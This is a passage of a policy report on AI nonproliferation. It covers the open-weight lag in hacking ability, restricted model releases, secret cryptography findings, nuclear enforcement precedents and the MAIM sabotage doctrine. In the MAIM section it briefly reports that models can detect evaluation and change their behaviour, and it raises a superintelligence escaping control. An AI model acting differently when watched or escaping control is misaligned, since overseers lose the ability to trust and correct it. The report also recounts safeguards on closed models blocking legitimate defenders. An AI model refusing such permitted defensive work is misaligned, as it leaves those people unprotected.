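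Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, needs no access to the weights. Secure hardware, which Gomes lists among the defences against it, protects only the weights and not the answers sold to customers. Developers can block accounts that ask suspiciously systematic questions. They can also put hidden marks in the answers, which may help to prove copying afterwards but won't prevent it. The Business Times reported that better defences by American companies contributed to the delay of Z.AI's next large model. The only complete protection is not to sell access, which means losing the revenue.

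Independent rediscovery is the hardest to control because the second team takes nothing from the first. Suppose that each competing laboratory has a 10% chance per month of finding a particular result. With one competitor, the secret lasts ten months on average. With five, the chance that at least one of them finds it in a given month is:

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

The secret then lasts about two and a half months, however well the first laboratory guards it. Chip controls can lower each competitor's chances of discovering it too, and an agreement among the laboratories could do more.

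### The gap between open and closed models

Once a model's weights are public, anyone with enough chips can use its capabilities, so the lag between closed and open-weight models roughly measures how long a capability stays exclusive. According to the estimates collected in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, open models were about three months behind the best closed ones in general capability in October 2025. The average lag for the first months of 2026 was four months, or eight points on Epoch AI's index, which is similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

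The delay has been longer for hacking. In July 2026 AISI tested GLM-5.2, a Z.AI model, on 70 short tasks and found it about as good as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. Lee and Barry (2026) reached a similar result for GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

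The newest measurement is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, published on 8 December 2026. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. The two models performed comparably on three new simulated networks with stronger security than the earlier ones, though neither completed the hardest network.

| Published | Source | What it measured | Delay |
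|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General capability | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General capability | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Lee and Barry | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | AISI | Hacking | About 5 months |

A delay of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a July hacking test, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. Closed models had improved sharply that spring, so a model only a few months behind was much less capable.

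The estimated delay also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a delay of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, so the private results are probably more accurate.

Kimi K3.1 Pro caught up with Mythos 5 without a new pretraining run, so a compute threshold that counted only pretraining would not have stopped Moonshot. Maier writes that the model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training, which included much more reinforcement learning.

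Chinese companies make the strongest open models, but French and American companies also publish weights. The French company Mistral released the trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). Amazon released Ergo on 1 December. Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, while Claude Opus 5.5, a closed model, passed 85% at ten times the cost, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). An agreement to restrict open weights would therefore need to include at least China, the United States and the European Union.

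### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations in April 2026, but warned in its announcement that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate" (quoted in Lambert, 2026, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*).

Two months later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. Safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model, according to the company's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic kept Mythos 5 restricted. OpenAI later took a similar approach with Astra, a model it said had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability. It planned a broad release but at first limited the strongest hacking functions to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

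The June release ended the exclusive period after two months, but Anthropic could still monitor Fable 5's users and tighten its safeguards. The more important wait, about half a year, was for a model of this class that no company could monitor. Lambert, who writes about open models, thinks GLM-5.3 had crossed Mythos Preview's threshold by early October, within six months of the April announcement. AISI's comparison of Mythos 5 with Kimi K3.1 Pro gives about five months. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that a successful attack with the Chinese model cost about $42.

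In August more than 100 companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks using AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). One reason for concern is that software makers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, and an attacker who reads the fix can work out the flaw it repairs. In an Epoch AI experiment described in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. One attack let a malicious website copy files from a visitor's computer.

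Lambert had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had become open-weight in April, since little seemed to have changed in the month after GLM-5.3's weights came out. A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October, which some called "Black October", made him less sure that "fine" was the right word. He still largely stands by the argument and points out that finding an exploit is only one step in an attack.

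His evidence is weaker than it looks because, by the time GLM-5.3 came out, defenders had spent months using Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws. The quiet month that followed may show that the delay worked, and it is little evidence of what criminals would have done with the same model in April.

### The cryptography findings of 2026

At first Anthropic published what its models discovered about cryptography. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how researchers used Mythos Preview to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. They also found a new way to attack a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither result affected a system in use, so publication let other cryptographers check the findings at little risk.

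On 30 November the company also published a theoretical quantum attack related to some of the newer encryption standards. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) write in *The world is not ending* that independent cryptographers said the attack wasn't practical.

The companies handled a separate set of findings very differently. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had since the summer been reporting unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption to CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government. VandeHei reports that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal it. He adds that it is unclear whether all of them paused. The NSA disputed reports that it had requested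 a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

On 2 December the NSA publicly called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods that should also withstand quantum computers. The NSA and two other government bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods, but they did not announce a pause.

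The existence of the findings thus stayed secret for several months, and the methods are still secret. But the warning itself gives rivals useful information. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that this pointed to secret work on a bomb. A rival reading the December statements would learn more than Flyorov did. They confirm that the weaknesses exist and that the post-quantum standards don't share them, so a rival would know to look in the older systems. The government could hardly have persuaded organisations to replace those systems without disclosing this.

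The methods may also need to stay secret for longer than closed models usually keep their lead over open-weight ones. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. If the government learned of the weaknesses in August 2026, protecting just these two companies would require up to ten months of secrecy, and most hospitals and banks will probably take longer to move. Open-weight models have been matching closed ones at hacking in four to seven months. Progress in mathematics may follow a different schedule, but it would be risky to assume that it allows much more time.

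Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. She argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. She is a Turing Award winner and also co-founded a company that sells encryption products. The joint statement supports her argument, since two companies found weaknesses separately. But both companies are American and have similar resources, so their findings don't show how soon a Chinese laboratory would find them.

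A pause would protect against theft, because spies can't steal a method that nobody has developed. It would protect against rediscovery only if China paused too. The case for a pause is stronger for research on breaking the older cryptographic systems. These already have replacements, so finding a more practical way to break them would add little to their defence. Testing the replacements is far more valuable, because organisations are about to depend on them, and a general halt to cryptographic research would stop that testing too.

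### The dispute over open weights

The main argument for restricting open weights is that publication can't be undone. AISI acknowledges benefits such as private hosting and independent safety research, but considers the release of a highly capable hacking model a "persistent and irreversible risk". Defenders also move more slowly than attackers. Papadatos, a critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, says that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot. The same article says that the White House's voluntary framework reviews some closed models for hacking risk but reportedly doesn't cover open ones, which no company can withdraw once they are published.

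Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restrictions may move the risk instead of reducing it. People who lose access to open models could turn to unapproved tools, become more dependent on foreign cloud companies, or choose suppliers outside Western regulation. Authorities would then see less of what those people were doing.

The evidence for this is indirect. Gomes points to a network that smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, and to a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using prohibited AI tools. If people evade restrictions on chips and workplace AI tools, they are likely to evade a limit on weights too, but these examples don't show that evasion would cancel out the limit's benefit, particularly when the aim is a delay of several months.

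Gomes also argues that restricting open weights does not address the real weakness, because customers can remove safeguards from closed models whenever the developer lets them train the models further. That is a fair criticism of how companies sell access, but a company can inspect the training data and close the account. Nobody can do either once the weights are on someone else's computer.

The argument about access is stronger. Gomes cites research that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the type of chip used for AI. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters and China about 15%. Most other countries can't train a frontier model, so they must download or rent one from abroad. Renting may be cheap, but it can mean sending patients' or citizens' data to a foreign company that could change the model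 or end the service. A country that downloads the weights can adapt the model to its own language and keep using it even if relations with the supplier break down.

These concerns reached the UN Security Council in September 2026. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Pakistan's representative said safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, gave the Council an example. When OpenAI's models hacked his company that summer, his staff tried to defend it with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked them, so they used an open Chinese model instead. Better access for verified defenders could have solved that problem, though a small company in a country with poor relations with Washington might not get it.

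Gomes proposes putting controls in chips rather than restricting downloads. Chips would keep signed records of large training runs and check in periodically with an overseer, and the most capable models would run only on approved machines. This last requirement would make those models much less open than they are now. The plan would also not cover older chips and home computers. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer hardware matched frontier performance within a year or less.

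A permanent ban on open weights would seriously disadvantage countries without frontier models, and it would probably fail once enough developers could build equally capable models. Temporarily delaying the release of weights for models with a specific dangerous ability is easier to justify, especially if defenders in every country get early access. But if only American companies delayed release, users could download a Chinese model instead.

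Moonshot's attempt to weaken Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills suggests that at least one Chinese developer already accepts that some abilities should not be in a published model. A modest first agreement could require independent testers to check such changes before a developer releases the weights. In this case, AISI published its results about a month after Moonshot released the weights.

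## What happens when a state breaks the rules

An agreement to test open-weight models before release would need a way to respond to a developer that released a model without waiting for the tests. The nuclear system has a formal procedure for violations, and governments have used it often enough to show where it stalls.

### From the inspectors to the Security Council

When inspectors cannot reconcile their findings with what a state has declared, they ask the state for an explanation, sometimes for years, while the IAEA's director general reports the answers to the agency's board. The board may then find the state in "non-compliance" with its safeguards agreement. The agency's statute requires the board to report such a finding to the Security Council (UK government, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, 2026).

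The board decides by vote and no member has a veto, so a state's allies need a majority to block a finding. The board's own penalties are mild. It can cut off technical assistance and recommend that the agency's full membership suspend the state's privileges. The Council's powers are far stronger, but using them takes nine of fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member.

Rost (2026) borrows a test of accountability from political theory in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, a comparison of ways to oversee AI. The test requires that someone can observe what an actor does, make the actor justify it before a competent body, and impose consequences if the justification fails. Nuclear inspectors and the board have often managed the first two, but the consequences depend on five governments that rarely want the same thing.

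### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let IAEA inspectors verify its material until 1992. It told them it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on one occasion. The inspectors' samples contained plutonium of several different ages, which meant that North Korea had separated plutonium more than once and probably had more than it admitted. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two waste sites. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it announced that it would leave the treaty.

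The board found North Korea in breach on 1 April and reported it to the Council. On 11 May the Council asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no penalty. American officials considered bombing the reactor site in 1994, but they feared a war that would devastate South Korea. Instead they negotiated a deal that froze North Korea's plutonium production under IAEA monitoring, in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors.

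The freeze lasted eight years and collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and announced its withdrawal from the NPT on 10 January 2003. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea gave one day's, arguing that it had served the rest in 1993 before suspending its first withdrawal. The board reported North Korea to the Council again in February, and the Council discussed the matter in April but adopted nothing. North Korea tested a bomb on 9 October 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions five days later.

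Detection worked well in North Korea. Inspectors caught the false declaration 13 years before the country's first nuclear test, and their discovery led to a freeze that probably kept its arsenal smaller for years. But the governments that could have forced it to comply feared the consequences. The United States feared a war, and China feared the collapse of a neighbour.

The case also exposed a weakness in the treaty's withdrawal clause. A departing state must explain which "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests, but the other members cannot reject the explanation. Its safeguards agreement normally lapses when it leaves. A state can therefore import nuclear technology as a member in good standing, learn to use it, and withdraw. In 2009 the Council declared that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before withdrawing, and encouraged suppliers to demand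 the right to take their equipment back. A seller of AI chips could put the same condition in its contracts, but a buyer that returned the chips would still have any model it had trained on them.

### Syria

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus. Syria had not yet joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States threatened air strikes, and Russia, Syria's ally, helped arrange an alternative in which Syria would join the treaty and surrender its chemical weapons. The UN Security Council made this binding on 27 September. Although the civil war continued, ships had taken the last of the declared chemicals out of the country by the middle of 2014.

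This is probably the best result enforcement has achieved in any of these cases. It required a credible threat of force and a permanent member that preferred to see its ally disarmed rather than bombed.

But the attacks continued. On 4 April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun. A joint team from the UN and the OPCW blamed the Syrian government. Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate that autumn, and the team closed. Russia and China had already vetoed sanctions over earlier attacks. The United States bombed a Syrian air base in 2017, and attacked again with Britain and France in 2018 after the chlorine attack on Douma. The Security Council did not authorize either action.

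The OPCW's members found a partial way around the veto. In June 2018 they voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation's staff identify who had carried out attacks in Syria. Those investigators have since blamed the Syrian air force for several. In 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights, a trivial punishment for a government fighting for survival. Reported attacks became much rarer after 2018. The air strikes may have helped, though by then the government had also won back much of the territory it was fighting over.

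Syria's government offered to help find the hidden parts of the country's chemical weapons program only after rebels overthrew President Assad in December 2024 and a new government took over. The OPCW has estimated that there may be more than 100 sites to check.

### Iran

The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005, over nuclear work it had hidden for nearly two decades, and reported the case to the UN Security Council in February 2006. Russia and China did not use their vetoes. The Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium and imposed sanctions in December 2006, then tightened them until 2010. Iran kept adding centrifuges, but the sanctions, together with heavier American and European ones on its oil and banks, helped bring about serious negotiations.

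The resulting 2015 deal limited Iran to 300 kg of uranium enriched to no more than 3.67%, with close monitoring. In return, the Council lifted its sanctions through Resolution 2231. The resolution, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), also set its own provisions to expire ten years after the deal's adoption.

Resolution 2231 included a mechanism called snapback. Normally, a permanent member of the Security Council can veto new sanctions. Under snapback, a party to the Iran nuclear deal could report a serious breach, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto such a resolution, so Russia and China could not by themselves stop the sanctions from returning.

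The United States left the deal in May 2018, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran kept to the limits. Iran began exceeding them a year later, and in 2021 it started enriching uranium to 60%. France, Germany and Britain triggered snapback in August 2025, shortly before it was due to expire. Russia and China proposed a six-month delay, but it received four votes in favor and nine against, according to Scoop's *UN Security Council Blocks China-Russia Resolution On Iran Sanctions* (2025). The sanctions returned on 27 September.

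At a meeting in June 2026, Russia and China argued that nobody had validly triggered snapback and that the Council had finished with the Iranian nuclear issue, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. That September, the committee that should oversee the sanctions still had no chair or expert panel, according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). A week later, Russia and China vetoed an American attempt to extend the panel's mandate, according to Iranian state broadcaster PressTV's *Russia, China veto US backed anti-Iran resolution at UN Security Council* (2026). Snapback stopped the two countries from blocking the sanctions in law, but they can still refuse to apply them and stop the monitors from working.

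### The attacks on Iran and what inspectors can still see

By 2025 the IAEA had spent more than six years asking Iran about traces of uranium at places it had never declared. On 12 June its board found Iran in non-compliance again. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. Israel and the United States attacked again on 28 February 2026, starting a longer war.

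The 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating and ended most inspections. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in July. It signed an agreement in September to resume cooperation, but cancelled the agreement in November after the agency's board passed another resolution criticizing Iran. Inspectors returned to many of the undamaged sites that autumn, according to the IAEA (2025), but the visits stopped when the bombing resumed in February. Since then inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power station, which accounts for three of Iran's 22 declared nuclear facilities, most recently from 12 to 15 September.

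The largest unknown is the enriched uranium. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60% when the bombing began, and inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it. At 60%, that contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Murphy's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that the agency believes more than 200 kg remains at one site but cannot check. Satellite photographs have shown regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran stored some of this uranium.

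Inspectors have also never seen an enrichment plant that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. The IAEA planned to visit on 13 June, but the bombing started that day. Diplomats think the plant is in the Isfahan tunnels, but the IAEA doesn't know exactly where it is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

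The board put off reporting the June 2025 finding at five meetings, to give Iran time to cooperate. It referred the case to the Council on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with eight abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The Council has since discussed the referral, over Russian and Chinese objections, according to PressTV's *China slams US policy on Iran* (2026). New sanctions are unlikely because Russia and China can veto them. When the board referred Iran to the Council in 2006, a binding resolution followed within six months.

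Iran's foreign ministry blames the non-compliance on the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). But the attacks cannot explain the original finding, which came a day before the first bombs and concerned much older questions. Iran has a better argument for limiting access, because a country that expects to be bombed has an obvious reason not to tell inspectors where its uranium is. It told the agency in November that it could not discuss inspections while the American president was publicly threatening its nuclear sites, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). It also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its programme.

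The agency says that safeguards are a legal duty no state may suspend. Western governments add that no technical obstacle prevents a visit, in a statement quoted in Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). They are right about the law, but after a year and a half inspectors have still not returned to the bombed sites. Iranian lawmakers have responded to the referral with a bill to leave the NPT (PressTV, *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board*, 2026), and leaving would also end the legal duty to accept safeguards.

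Inspectors in Iran uncovered past nuclear work that the country had hidden, and measured its dangerous stockpile of enriched uranium almost to the kilogram. Their reports also made the 2015 deal enforceable for as long as both sides wanted it. The bombing set back Iran's ability to enrich more uranium but left the stockpile unmeasured, so nobody outside Iran can say with confidence whether the country is now further from a bomb.

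### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long a state would need, after deciding to break the rules, to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. Turning the material into a usable weapon takes longer. Warning is useful only if:

time to detect + time to decide + time for the response to work < breakout time

American officials estimated that the 2015 deal lengthened Iran's breakout time from two or three months to about a year. By May 2025, American intelligence estimated that it was probably less than a week. Iran's stockpile of uranium enriched to 60% explains most of the change. Each step of enrichment requires less work than the one before because there is less unwanted material to remove, and reaching 60% takes about 99% of the work needed to reach 90%.

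The formal procedure is slow by comparison:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| North Korea's withdrawal to first UN nuclear sanctions, 2003–06 | 45 months |
| Finding against Iran to first UN sanctions, 2005–06 | 15 months |
| Finding against Iran to referral, 2025–26 | 15 months |
| Snapback complaint to return of sanctions, 2025 | 30 days |
| Example training run of 10²⁶ FLOP | 90 days |
| Copying the weights of Kimi K3 | 37 minutes |

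A developer could finish five such training runs, one after another, in the time the board took to refer Iran. Only snapback would be fast enough, and only if someone detected the run in its first 60 days. If detection came on the 60th day, the sanctions would begin on the day the model was finished, too late to have any effect.

An AI model's weights can be copied faster than any government could respond. After a theft, a government can punish the thief or prepare its defences, but it cannot undo the copying. Rules against copying therefore have to prevent it or deter it with the threat of a penalty.

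The comparison makes training look slightly worse than it is, because a finished model is not yet an advantage. Its owner still needs enough chips to run it and time to put it to use, just as a state with weapons-grade uranium still has to build a bomb. A model that speeds up military logistics might take years to matter, while one that finds and exploits software flaws could matter within days.

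### Penalties for breaking an AI agreement

The obvious lesson of snapback is that states should agree on the consequences before anyone breaks the rules. The agreement Daley describes would do this. The United States and China would have to enforce it outside the Security Council, because each could veto any measure against itself. A breach might automatically release the other side from its own limits, or end some form of trade or technical cooperation.

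The penalty has to be large if detection is unreliable. In the first payoff table used earlier for an AI race, a country gained 14 points by racing while its rival held back. If it had a 30% chance of being caught, and kept its gain either way, the penalty would have to exceed:

14 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 47 points

That is most of the 60 points that each country gets from mutual restraint. Governments may hesitate to impose such a heavy penalty on an important trading partner, especially if the evidence is ambiguous, and a rival that expects them to hesitate will take the threat less seriously. Automatic penalties avoid this problem but make false alarms more harmful. The parties would also have to agree on who may trigger the penalties. In 2020 the United States tried to use snapback against Iran two years after leaving the nuclear deal, and nearly every other Security Council member refused to recognise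 the attempt.

Cutting off chips is a more practical penalty against most countries, since few companies make advanced ones. A government that relied on imported chips would risk losing replacements, repairs and every later generation. But the chips it already had would keep working, so a cutoff would do more to discourage the next violation than to stop the current one. It would also put little pressure on the United States, and its effect on China will shrink as Huawei's production grows.

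Governments could use domestic law to act against companies much faster than the Council acts against states. The CWC requires its members to make violations a crime for their own citizens, and an AI treaty could do the same. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a general-purpose AI developer's worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. California's SB 53 sets a maximum of $1 million per violation, which is about 0.1% of the $960 million that the chips for the example run would cost. Courts could do more by ordering a company to stop, and prosecutors could do more by charging its executives.

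Such laws would help against a company that hid a training run from its own government, but not against a government that had ordered the run, which is the violation a rival would fear most.

### The threat to disable a rival's project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) proposed a harsher response. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state that saw a rival making a bid for superintelligence would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and that each side, knowing this, would hold back. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

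Hendrycks and his co-authors think this is already roughly the situation, whether or not anyone adopts it as a policy. A rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival whether it gave the rival overwhelming power or escaped control, and no government would wait for either outcome without acting. Superintelligence projects also depend on large, fixed and conspicuous data centres, which would be hard to protect completely.

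MAIM has real advantages over the procedure that failed in North Korea. It needs no vote, so it could restrain a state that holds a veto. The state that felt threatened would carry out the threat itself, and could do so before a training run ended. The threat would not even have to be reliable. Suppose that, in the same payoff table, a country whose project was disabled ended up with 30 points instead of 74. Holding back is worth 60, so racing stops being worthwhile once the chance of being disabled exceeds:

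(74 − 60) ÷ (74 − 30) ≈ 32%

This calculation leaves out what the attacked country does next. Iran had no nuclear weapons when Israel and the United States bombed it, and the fighting still grew. In September 2026, more than six months into the war, American forces destroyed five Iranian oil tankers in a week and Iran struck American targets in Jordan, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). The United States and China both have nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that governments make clear in advance how they would escalate, and that they build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. These steps might contain a crisis, but an attacked government would still have to decide within hours whether to expect more attacks.

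MAIM also requires a state to recognise a dangerous project before it has done any harm. During the Cold War, each side threatened to answer a nuclear strike, which nobody could miss. The example run would use about a twentieth of the largest operating data centre, which might be serving millions of ordinary customers at the same time. Even full access to a rival's model might not reveal whether it was dangerous. Rost notes that recent models can detect when someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour. A government could attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one, and a rival that knew this might gamble on being missed.

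Red lines for AI are also hard to draw because capabilities improve a little with each model, whereas a nuclear test is a distinct event. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that states distinguish destabilising projects from acceptable uses of AI, but Anthropic and an outside expert could not agree on whether the company had crossed its own published threshold for AI-accelerated research. If the line is vague, each side can cross it gradually without taking any step that seems worth a war. States could instead set a fixed compute limit, but better algorithms will soon let developers reach the same capabilities while staying below it.

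Supporters of MAIM can reply that nuclear deterrence also survived ambiguity and false alarms, and that a government facing a decisive threat would act on imperfect evidence. This is believable, and it gives both countries good reason to avoid frightening each other. But it makes MAIM more convincing as a description of a danger than as a way to enforce an agreement.

The experience in Iran also suggests that a state expecting sabotage will disperse its chips, hide its data centres, keep copies of its models elsewhere, and suspect any inspector of scouting targets for the next attack. Threats of sabotage would therefore tend to undermine the inspections that could show whether sabotage was necessary. Disabling a data centre could stop an unfinished training run, but it would not affect weights that had already been copied elsewhere.

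## What states have agreed about AI so far

Inspectors and penalties need a rule to enforce, and states have agreed on very few rules for AI. The older bans on chemical and biological weapons still apply when AI is involved, but most of the agreements that states have made about AI itself are much weaker. They run roughly from the most binding to the least:

| Agreement | Who joined | What it requires | Who checks |
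|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Signatories include the US, Britain, Japan and the EU | Laws that protect human rights and democracy from misuse of AI | Members report to each other |
| Decision on autonomous weapons, 2026 | 128 states | Two more years of work on an "instrument" | Nobody |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Cooperation on the risks of frontier models | Nobody |
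| US-China statement, 2024 | Both governments | Human control of any decision to use nuclear weapons | Nobody |
| UN Global Dialogue, 2026 | Open to all UN members | Nothing beyond discussion | Nobody |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16 companies at first | Published safety frameworks with limits on risk | Anyone who reads the frameworks |

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the European Union. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature on 5 September 2024 and is the first treaty on AI meant to be legally binding. Governments that join must ensure that public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democratic institutions and the rule of law. They must assess risks, give people a way to challenge decisions that harm them, and consider whether some uses call for a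 moratorium or a ban. The duty is looser for private companies, because each government that joins may apply the convention's rules to them directly or address the risks by other means.

A state that joins the Council of Europe's AI convention doesn't have to apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, though those activities must still comply with international law. The convention doesn't cover national defence at all, because the Council's 1949 founding statute excludes defence from its work. Research on AI systems not yet available for use is also mostly exempt.

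These exceptions exclude almost everything a nonproliferation agreement would cover. Under the security exemption, an intelligence agency could train a model to break into foreign networks, and a company's unreleased frontier model would usually count as research. The biological weapons treaty, by contrast, is aimed at what governments do in the name of defence. The security exemption probably helped attract signatures from countries with large intelligence services, including the United States, Britain and Israel, which all signed on the first day.

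The convention has no inspectors. Each state that joins must have an independent domestic body to oversee the rules and must report on its compliance within two years of joining. Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine signed in the first half of 2025, but the convention comes into force only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council. A year after it opened for signature, it did not have enough ratifications. China and Russia have not signed.

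### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

The longest attempt to write a treaty about military AI has been under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement that restricts weapons such as landmines and incendiary bombs through separate protocols. The talks concern autonomous weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) follows UN guidance in defining these as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. A rule on them would be arms control rather than nonproliferation, but the talks are a good test of whether many states, including the main military powers, can agree on anything binding about AI.

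Experts first met in 2014 and met again in 2015 and 2016. In 2016 the convention's members set up a Group of Governmental Experts, according to dig.watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. By 2023 the group's task was still only to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2025). That wording let members work on the contents of a treaty without agreeing that there would be one.

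The group met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to work on a draft by its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch. In September 2025, 42 countries supported using the draft as the basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). Diplomats doubted until the last day that the group would agree on a report, because of American and Russian opposition (Le Poidevin, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, 2026).

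The group adopted a report on 4 September 2026. In den Bosch described its contents to a preparatory meeting the following week, according to an unofficial transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). The report describes what an autonomous weapon is and affirms that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies to such weapons. It requires enough human control and judgement to comply with that law. It also lists ways to reduce risks over a weapon's life, starting with the requirement that people can understand the weapon's likely effects, and covers who is responsible when something goes wrong.

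It is doubtful how far states really agreed on this text. Austria told the same meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. A legal analysis, EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), questions whether states that accepted the same description of the weapons really agreed about them. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judges that the report understated the progress of the talks but was still a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. The decision on whether to negotiate one was left to the convention's Review Conference in November.

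### The November conference

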